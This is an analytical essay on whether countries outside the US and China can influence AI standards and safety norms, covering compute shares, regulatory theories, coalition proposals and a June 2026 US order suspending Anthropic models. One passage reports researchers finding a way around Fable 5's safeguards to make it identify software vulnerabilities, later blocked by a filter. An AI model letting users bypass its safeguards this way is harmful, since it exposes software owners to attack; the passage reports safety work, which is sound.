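# Can countries outside the AI frontier shape international AI standards and safety norms? The role of multi-country scientific assessments

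## The frontier countries, the others, and the bodies where AI rules are discussed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, the models behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of them (UN News, 2026). People in nearly every other country use these systems, compete with them for work, or receive scams that criminals write with them, and their governments want a say in the technical standards and looser safety norms that developers follow. One way governments have tried to gain influence is through multi-country scientific assessments, reports in which experts from many countries review existing research for governments without prescribing policy.

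### Who is at the frontier

*Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations in early 2026, attributes around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity to the United States and China, along with 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, against 13 from everywhere else. Both figures are roughly right. The first probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 large machines in which the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, gave the same split for May 2025. The 90% therefore covers only large clusters that were publicly known more than a year ago.

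In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* added an estimate that uses customs records to trace AI chips to the country where they end up. By this estimate, the two countries have about 82% of the computing power shipped since 2022. The rest of the world has close to a fifth, nearly double its share in the cluster data. The two methods count different things, so neither estimate refutes the other.

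For data on models, most people rely on Epoch's list of "notable" ones. Epoch's staff pick these by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation, so the list is not a complete count, and a notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), used a snapshot of the list from 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, has higher numbers for the same year. It may have used a later snapshot, since Epoch keeps adding older models, but this is a guess.

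| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations |
| Notable models, 2025 (February 2026 snapshot) | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations |
| AI computing power by country of destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |

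The two countries made between 84% and 88% of the notable models of 2025, depending on the count used, which is about the same share as in the 2024 figures.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, and the gap is wider when measured by who owns the chips than by where they are located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. (Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, which would raise the share to perhaps 7 or 8%.) Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71%. China belongs at the frontier because its developers have built models that rival the best American ones with less computing power. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top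 American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 the top American model led by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

"Frontier country" is also shorthand for a country where certain AI firms are based. Private companies produced about nine in ten notable models in 2025; OpenAI released 19 of the 95 in Stanford's count, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) points out that a small number of companies make many of the most important decisions: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Governments still have formidable powers over these companies, but persuading the US or Chinese government does not by itself persuade the developers.

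### Everyone else

All other countries count as outside the frontier because none of them is home to several developers of the strongest models. The group includes countries with little else in common, from the United Kingdom, France and South Korea to Kenya and Barbados, an island state of fewer than 300,000 people. Within this group, a middle power is a country with enough wealth, market size, expertise or control of supplies to act independently. The Global South is the loose group of developing and emerging countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Some countries, such as India, fit both labels.

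The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Stanford HAI attributes its work to Google when counting models by organisation. The British government can regulate what DeepMind does in Britain, but the parent company and most of its computing power are under American jurisdiction. That makes the UK a middle power with unusually good access. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the UK similarly, citing its strong base in safety research and open channels to both Washington and Beijing.

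France has Mistral AI and South Korea has LG's research arm, among others. Their models appear on lists of notable models but don't lead the field, so both countries are middle powers too. The Netherlands and Taiwan have influence through the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. The UN Panel's report lists both steps among those in the supply chain where one provider has at least 80% of the world market.

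The data centres in a country can overstate its position in AI, because foreign companies may use them and help run them. A planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would put the United Arab Emirates high in any ranking by location, but Epoch AI lists American companies among the campus's users, and the local firm G42 is to operate it in partnership with them. The Emirates count as a middle power because of their money and energy. Hong Kong, which the Stanford figures list separately, counts with China. The European Union counts as a single actor outside the frontier where it legislates or negotiates as one, and as 27 countries where its members sit separately.

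This dependence extends to wealthy countries. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. It describes the AI divide as a gap in countries' ability to influence how the technology develops, which access to a chatbot does not close. A ministry that rents an American model, or downloads a Chinese one whose weights are public, can use the system but has little control over the standards and safeguards built into it.

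These governments also want different things. ECFR thinks most middle powers currently have little interest in joint regulation and care more about innovation. It cites Japan's AI law and India's light-touch approach.

### Standards, norms and how they come to bind

A technical standard is a written specification or procedure that a standards body has adopted. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out what an organisation must have in place to manage its AI systems, such as assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing risk. An auditor can certify that an organisation complies, but no company has to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

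A safety norm is a shared expectation of how developers or states should behave, whether or not anyone has written it into law. For example, a company building frontier models is expected to publish and follow a plan for managing the risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such a plan in 2025. The norm does not specify what the plan must contain, and the companies' documents can differ a good deal.

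Either kind of text can start out voluntary and become binding. Most directly, a legislature can copy the content into law. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to do this with risk-management practices that companies first adopted voluntarily. A law can also refer to a standard without copying it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows the officially recognised European standards for a requirement is legally presumed to meet that requirement. The company can prove compliance another way, but that takes more work and carries more risk, so following the voluntary standard becomes the normal way to reach the market. Buyers can also make a standard compulsory for their suppliers, as a health ministry does when it buys only certified systems.

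Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. This matters for countries that write few standards themselves, because they may later have to base national law on texts they did not help draft.

### Where the talking happens

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the two scientific assessments. Governments asked for it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. Its writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU as nominators of its advisory panel members. The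 countries include China but not the United States.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) in February 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations (2026) expects a first comprehensive report in 2027, following the preliminary report of July 2026.

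The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and moved to Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Each host chooses the theme and drafts the closing text. The summits produce declarations or sets of pledges, not treaties.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the Dialogue the first international AI forum to seat all 193 members together. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet provided for any sessions after that, whereas the Scientific Panel has a three-year remit.

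AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Ten governments and blocs, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. China was not among them. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two best-known members, the British and American institutes, have also dropped "safety" from their names and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

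Three organisations dominate formal international standards. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies and run a joint committee on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are states, and companies take part in its technical work. Europe has its own bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards that support the AI Act.

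Smaller groups exist alongside these bodies, and the frontier countries lead two of the newest. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chatham House says the UN process can neither bind the United States or China nor compete with these groups, but is useful for helping other countries agree on common terms and tests.

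### Five levels of influence

Officials and researchers use "influence" to mean anything from having a seat at a meeting to changing a product. A good deal of disagreement about inclusive governance comes from confusing these meanings.

Suppose most people in a country of eight million speak a language that has little text online. The United Nations panel notes that models give unsafe answers more readily in such languages than in English, so the country's government wants developers to run safety tests in them. An international committee is drafting a standard for testing chatbots.

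1. Being present: the country sends a delegate, who attends the meetings.
2. Setting the agenda: at the delegate's request, the committee takes up testing in languages other than English, which it had not planned to discuss.
3. Changing a text: the next draft gains a clause telling developers to test in every language in which they offer the product.
4. Having the text adopted: the committee approves the standard with the clause still in it, and other governments begin to cite it in their laws or purchasing rules.
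5. Changing what developers or frontier countries do: a company in California or Hangzhou runs the tests, finds that its model explains in this language how to do things it refuses to explain in English, and repairs the fault before release.

The evidence gets harder to find further down the list. Attendance sheets are enough to show whether a country reached the first level, and comparing drafts can usually show whether it reached the third, if the drafts are public. The fifth level requires showing that the company would not have run the tests anyway, when it may well have had customers in the country and other reasons to run them. Companies seldom publish enough about their internal decisions for an outsider to tell.

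A country can also succeed at one level and fail at a later one. The committee might keep the clause but add "where practicable". The country would then have changed a text and had it adopted, but developers would carry on as before. Countries need not reach the levels in order. A government with a large enough market could skip the committee and ban the sale of any chatbot that lacks test results in its language. If the developers complied, it would have reached the fifth level without passing through the first.

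## Theories of how countries without frontier developers could influence AI rules

Most theories about AI rules borrow from an older debate in political science about who writes the rules of the world economy. They differ over where a country's influence comes from: the size of its market, its place in a supply chain, its vote, its diplomatic contacts, or its experts' knowledge.

### The sceptical theory: large markets decide

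Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, made the sceptical case in his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*. He argued that governments that regulate large markets make the rules and everyone else follows, and that agreement among these great powers is both necessary and sufficient for global regulation to work. In a 2007 summary for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he identified the great powers as the United States and the European Union. A small country that exports to them has to adapt to their rules because it can't afford to lose the sales, whereas the two powers lose little if it keeps its own rules.

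Great powers don't always agree. Changing a national rule costs money and angers the firms that built their products around it. When those costs are too high for a large economy, coordination tends to fail; Cato Unbound mentions genetically modified food among Drezner's cases. The book sorts the possible results by who disagrees with whom:

| | Great powers agree with each other | Great powers disagree |
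|---|---|---|
| Other countries want much the same as a great power | Harmonised standards | Rival standards, each with its own followers |
| Other countries want something different | Club standards, which the great powers press on the rest | Sham standards |

If the United States and China are the great powers of AI, and they disagree, Drezner's theory predicts rival standards or sham ones. A sham standard looks like a rule but is too loose and ambiguous to have real effect, as the legal scholar Kal Raustiala explains in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007). A declaration that nearly every country signs but no developer has to act on would support the theory.

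Drezner, however, measures power by the size of a country's market, regardless of where the producers are. The EU has few frontier developers but a very large market, so by his measure it is a great power. Even this sceptical theory therefore allows for the EU to influence AI rules, and perhaps for a coalition of countries with a combined market of similar size to do so. Countries with small markets, such as Kenya or Barbados, would have almost no influence under the theory.

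Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance, replied in Cato Unbound that Drezner "badly overstates his case" because he treats companies, civil society and smaller states as having no real effect on regulation. Her objection about companies seems stronger for AI than it was in 2007, because a few developers now decide what safeguards a model has before any government sees it.

A large market also gives little influence to a government that lacks what *Even Giants* (2022) calls regulatory capacity, the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules. Monitoring is the hard part for frontier AI, given that the UN panel found most countries lack the expertise to assess these models.

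### Market-access conditions and the Brussels effect

A market-access condition allows a product to be sold in a country, or group of countries, only if it meets stated requirements. Companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow such a rule everywhere than to make a separate product for one market. When the rule comes from the EU, this is called the Brussels effect. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* describes two forms, in which firms voluntarily apply EU standards elsewhere or foreign governments copy EU laws.

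The name comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to wield this kind of unilateral influence across many areas of law, and that other states and international institutions could do little about it. She gives five conditions:

1. The market is large enough that companies don't want to leave it.
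2. The government has the regulatory capacity to write and enforce the rule.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other governments do. If another country's rule were stricter, a company would build its product to that one.
4. The rule applies to something that can't easily move away. Investors can shift their capital to another country, but a company that wants to sell to European consumers has to sell to them in Europe.
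5. Production is non-divisible, meaning that for legal, technical or economic reasons the company prefers one product for the whole world to several versions.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied these conditions to the EU's draft AI Act in a 2022 report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They expected some of its rules to spread, particularly those for systems that the draft classed as high-risk and that large American technology companies sell. Much of their analysis concerns the fifth condition, which depends on how early in development the compliant and non-compliant versions have to diverge. Developers can easily add a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine at the end of development, and show it only to Europeans. A requirement on training data applies from the start, so meeting it for one region alone could mean training a second model.

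Their report came out a few months before ChatGPT, when the EU had yet to settle its rules for general-purpose models, so it offers little evidence of how frontier developers behave. Unlike a carmaker with European factories, these developers can release a product everywhere else and wait to release it in the EU. Meta did this in 2024 despite the EU's market of some 450 million people, withholding Llama models that could read images and citing regulatory uncertainty.

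### A worked example

Suppose a government requires certain safeguards in every AI model sold in its country. A developer can leave the market and lose *v* in profit, build the safeguards into the one product it sells worldwide at a cost of *g*, or keep a separate compliant version for that market at a cost of *s*. It takes the cheapest option.

| Who imposes the rule | *v* | *g* | *s* | What the developer does |
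|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 2 | 4 | 6 | Leaves the market |
| Ten such countries together | 20 | 4 | 6 | Complies worldwide |
| The same ten, with a rule that is costlier to follow everywhere | 20 | 10 | 6 | Keeps two versions |

The rule spreads worldwide only when *g* is smaller than both *v* and *s*. New members raise *v* but don't change *g* or *s*, so growing can help a coalition that is too small, but it can't make up for a badly chosen rule. In the last row, a hundred countries would get the same result as ten. Their own citizens would use the safer version, which may be all they want, but that wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the other version to attack their hospitals.

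Stricter rules are thus more likely to stay regional, unless they also make it expensive to offer a separate version for other countries. Requiring tests before release looks promising because a developer that has tested a model for ten countries has already paid for the tests, and saves nothing by leaving the model untested for the rest. But it may still save money by fixing the problems those tests found only in the version it sells to those ten.

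The model leaves out at least three important things. One is retaliation by the developer's home government. If the US government responds to the rule with tariffs that cost each of the ten countries 3, the developer's costs and benefits stay the same, but the ten governments may decide that the rule isn't worth it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expects roughly this. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that a frontier developer who finds a European rule too annoying can quickly enlist the US administration against it. He thinks regulating foreign companies through one's own market works best the first time, while mid-level officials can negotiate the details and few politicians are paying attention. The EU's data protection law perhaps benefited from this, but AI now gets far too much attention for the approach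 to work again. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which sets rules for the most capable models, very effective, but he doubts that the EU could enforce those rules once they hurt developers.

The table also omits what the country loses when a developer leaves. In the first row, the developer gives up 2 by leaving. The country's hospitals, banks and programmers may lose much more, and their government knows this when it decides whether to threaten a developer. The government can bluff, but the developer can usually see how many customers it has there and what they use the product for.

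The third is defection. With *g* at 4, three countries are enough to make the developer comply worldwide, since their markets are together worth 6. The other seven get the safer product whether they join or not, so each has a reason to stay out and let others risk retaliation. The developer can also try to get members to leave one at a time by offering each a data centre or early access to its next model. The result holds after seven departures. After an eighth, *v* equals *g*, and after a ninth the developer leaves the market.

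### Control of supplies

A country that controls something essential to AI developers can influence AI rules even without a large market. According to Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, ASML's chip-printing machines could be used as a weapon to cut any country off from advanced AI chips. In a less famous example, Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, although China is the largest producer of the raw material. The theory predicts that such countries can extract concessions on AI rules that larger countries without a chokepoint can't.

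There is little sign of this so far. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but Washington pressed it to do so. A middle power's chokepoint therefore served a frontier country's policy, partly because the machines contain American technology, which gives the United States some legal control over them.

Using a chokepoint also tends to weaken it, because the target develops its own supply. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own producers. An embargo on chip-making machines would give the United States a strong reason to do the same, even if it took a long time. Leicht accepts that the semiconductor countries have real leverage over AI development, but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal" and that they would try it only if desperate.

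Middle powers could more plausibly use their chip supply in a bargain. Forethought, a research group, discusses a deal in which they keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. To stop the United States from backing out later, these countries could demand the means to destroy US data centres if access ended. Forethought places that idea at a late stage, after governments have grasped the strategic importance of AI. It's hard to imagine any American government agreeing to it, but the idea shows how difficult such a deal would be to enforce. A say in how developers test their models would be a separate demand, and the chip supply may not be enough to secure both that and access.

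### Votes, convening and brokerage

Small countries have formal rights in international bodies that they lack in the market. Each national body in ISO has one vote. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A little over a quarter of the votes can therefore block a text that both frontier countries want. The UN General Assembly also gives every state one vote, although its resolutions aren't binding. Countries that host or chair meetings can set the agenda.

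Under this theory, a majority of countries should be able to set agendas and change texts. The theory explains much less about what happens afterwards. Drezner would expect the great powers to ignore a text they dislike, or to weaken it until they are willing to sign. Leicht is similarly dismissive of a recent call at the UN for red lines on AI, and suspects that most of the powerful people in the field have never heard of it.

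Countries can gain influence by acting as brokers between rivals. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) describes some middle powers as "technological swing states" that have real technical capacity and haven't tied themselves exclusively to the United States or China. Tran argues that even full access to an AI model's internals may not reveal why it produces a given answer, and that rival governments can't verify each other's claims about their systems. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures. This shifts authority towards whoever runs trusted institutions for checking AI systems, and a country that both sides deal with could be well placed to run them.

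Tran describes a different strategy for each of three countries. South Korea is an American ally but sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, so it delays, hedges and bargains for exemptions. It obtained US waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore works with different powers on different tasks and offers governance frameworks that others can adopt. India translates between groups of countries. As chair of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

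The three countries achieved different things. India set an agenda and changed texts. Some industry groups used Singapore's 2019 framework as a template. South Korea got an exception for two of its companies from a rule that the United States had written alone, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the exception. None of the three cases includes a frontier developer that changed a model because of the broker. Tran disclaims any complete causal theory or simple link between a country's position in a network and its leverage. The study shows some ways in which a broker might matter, but it can't show that one has affected the safety of a frontier model.

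### Shared expertise

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, proposed a theory in which power comes from knowledge. In his 1992 account, an epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share some values, beliefs about what causes what, tests for whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. When an issue is new and technical, governments don't know their own interests, so they ask the experts, who explain the problem and propose options. If experts in several countries give the same answer, governments that have never negotiated with each other may start to want similar things.

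Haas had studied the agreement to clean up the Mediterranean. Algeria's government at first treated pollution control as an obstacle to development, but became more supportive as its own marine scientists gained influence inside the administration. The government's view of the country's interests changed even though the country's power did not.

Under this theory, multi-country scientific assessments can influence AI rules only if experts agree on the causes of a problem and have a way into government. AI researchers agree about some risks but disagree widely about others, such as how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems. Many of the best-informed researchers work for the developers. The theory also applies less well when a government already knows what it wants, and the US and Chinese governments both have firm views on AI as an economic and military asset.

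In *The New Global Rulers*, a 2011 book about private bodies that write international standards, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that technical expertise isn't enough to get one's way in ISO or the IEC. Companies also need to hear early that a standard is coming, and their country needs to arrive with one position. European countries each have a single national standards body at the top of a hierarchy, which passes information down to firms and carries an agreed position up, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations. In their surveys of companies, Europeans did better than Americans in product standards, even though American firms often led in the technology. In international accounting standards, the Americans had the well-organised system and did better.

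The comparison with accounting largely rules out the explanation that Europeans are simply more powerful. For AI, the theory predicts that South Korea or Germany could write more of an international standard than its share of frontier models would suggest. The theory is discouraging for poor countries, which would need to pay for a good national standards system and years of travel to committee meetings. It also covers only how standards are written, and developers may not follow them.

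### The dispute over strategy

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier development and look after themselves. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The summary from the Foundation for American Innovation lists hard questions that middle powers still face: how to guarantee access to imported models, which bottleneck in the AI economy to occupy, and how to support their citizens when income moves from workers to capital and from their country to the one where the AI is built.

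Leicht's strategy is meant to help countries live with rules that others make. He allows that a country that grows strong by pursuing its own interests might eventually affect AI development too. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he said middle powers probably won't build frontier models together.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is less pessimistic and recommends four "sovereign AI" strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it traded capital and energy for American models and data centres. It can share money, rules and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do. Or it can hedge by combining systems from several suppliers, as Japan does.

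Each strategy has drawbacks. Specialising takes large investments and a good guess about which parts will matter in ten years. Hedging requires expert buyers and may make every supplier suspicious. Chatham House warns that a country aligned with a superpower may have to adopt its standards even where they conflict with what people at home want. The country would then be giving up influence over rules in return for access. Only sharing is clearly aimed at influencing others, and it works best for countries that trust each other and can hold members to an agreement. Other pragmatists aim for even less. Brookings, for example, wants a modest collective effort that preserves choice, the ability to switch suppliers and some bargaining power.

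In a Project Syndicate article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. Developers would have to accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on red lines in time for the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

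This plan is a real-country version of the second row of the worked example. LaForge and Orr chose a good kind of rule, since tests and audits apply to a model or a company as a whole. The difficulty is the membership. India and Japan have both preferred light regulation, and the plan needs them to give that up, accept the risk of American retaliation and trust the others not to make a separate deal. LaForge and Orr concede that agreement will be difficult and cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as precedents, but the countries acting together in those cases did not depend on the other side for a product they were threatening to exclude.

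Canadian policy people discussed the same idea at a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, which BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported without naming the participants. One adviser said Canada needed a coalition because "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. Another participant had the impression from a trip to California that many people inside the frontier companies wanted middle powers to do more, because they didn't trust their own government to act in good faith. If that's right, a coalition would have some allies inside the companies, though they may not be the people who make the decisions.

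### The halt of June 2026

Four days before the Ottawa meeting, the United States showed how quickly it could cut off access to American AI models. On Tuesday 9 June, the American developer Anthropic had released Fable 5, a general-use model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm that Friday the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

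The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the order.

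Allies protested at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Carney said the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers. According to The Decoder, a European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". G7 leaders meeting in Évian discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and President Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). It's unclear whether any of this sped up the reversal. Anthropic and Bove both attribute it to the company's work with the US government, and neither mentions the allies.

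The halt doesn't fit Drezner's theory perfectly, because the United States got its way within hours through its jurisdiction over the producer, and the size of its market mattered little. A country outside the frontier has no equivalent power. The British AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so Britain's expertise had earned it a role in the process, but no say over the order. Afterwards Anthropic promised the US government early access to new models, joint research and information on safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the industry adopts that scale, American companies will have written the first draft of the norm.

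Still, the episode is weak evidence that Washington would cut off a country for regulating AI, because the stated reason was security and Americans lost access too. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued at the time that Europe was not much worse off, since OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and open models were only months behind. That argument would be weaker if the government restricted several developers at once. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that by the end of June OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request.

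A future order could also target individual countries. Checking every user's nationality is hard, but companies already block services by country. The trusted-partners scheme, which the allies wanted as protection, might make such pressure easier by letting Washington threaten to remove one country from the list without affecting the others. A government on the list could then lose its place for joining the coalition that LaForge and Orr propose.

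## Counts and surveys: who takes part and what they ask for

Votes, brokerage and shared expertise can only help a country that takes part in the discussion. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states were party to none of the seven international AI initiatives it examined, while seven were party to all of them. Supporters of a larger UN role in AI have quoted both figures ever since. The advisory body was a temporary group of 39 experts from 33 countries, according to the OECD (2025).

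### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The advisory body chose these seven initiatives:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

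Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were in all seven. This was almost inevitable because the sample included a G7 ministers' statement, which no other country can be party to. Two more countries were in six of the seven, and the one they were missing from must have been the G7 statement, so nine countries would have been in all of the sample without it.

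The 118 depends on what the advisory body left out, but not on the G7 statement. The body deliberately excluded UN texts, among them UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so counting either one as an eighth initiative would have reduced the 118 to roughly zero. The advisory body also didn't count a country as involved just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union.

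I wouldn't be fair to call the finding an artefact, though.

Absence from all seven initiatives follows a strong regional pattern. No country in the UN's Western group was missing from all of them, and only one of 23 in Eastern Europe was, compared with 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 48 of 54 in Africa. Rich countries started most of these initiatives and invited few others. People who repeat these numbers often leave out that the seven initiatives were a sample. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025), for example, describes the seven countries that belong to all seven as members of "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives".

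The count is also a poor guide to influence over AI. China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, so it could have been party to at most four of the seven. That puts it below Italy and Canada, although Italy clearly has less influence over AI than China does.

### What has changed since 2024

More countries signed the closing texts of the Paris and New Delhi summits than had signed at Bletchley, but the biggest change is the UN's Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues' figure of 193 countries for the Geneva meeting is the number entitled to attend. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, 163 countries sent delegations. Only 75 countries had been party to any of the seven earlier initiatives, so if all the delegations came from member states, at least 88 of the 118 countries that had been party to none were in Geneva.

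CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports that over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations attended. A count of delegations treats a minister with ten advisers the same as one diplomat from the country's permanent mission in Geneva. People from outside government had a harder time getting there. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* summarises a civil society report that asked the organisers to help participants from the Global South obtain visas.

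At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He didn't explain how the UN had counted them, and taken literally, the number is hard to believe. It leaves only 52 countries in Geneva with earlier experience, but 75 countries had been party to at least one of the seven initiatives. If the number were right, at least 23 of those 75 must have missed the meeting, compared with at most seven of the other 118, and it seems unlikely that experienced countries were so much more inclined to stay away. Every member state had also had the chance to discuss AI in the General Assembly in 2024. Guterres may have meant something narrower, such as international meetings devoted to AI governance.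 The number of newcomers was probably large under any sensible definition, but 111 shouldn't be treated as a reliable count.

Newcomers can also get important positions. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people.

### Seats on the standing bodies

The table uses the UN's regional groups. The Western group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye as well as Western Europe. The figures for the Safety Report come from the list of nominating countries in Bengio and colleagues. The figures for the UN Scientific Panel come from the panel members' countries as listed by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

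| | Western | Asia-Pacific | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Eastern Europe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN member states | 29 | 54 | 54 | 33 | 23 | 193 |
| National nominees to the Safety Report's advisory panel, 2026 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| UN Scientific Panel | 15 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 40 |
| Founders of the network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9, plus the European Commission |

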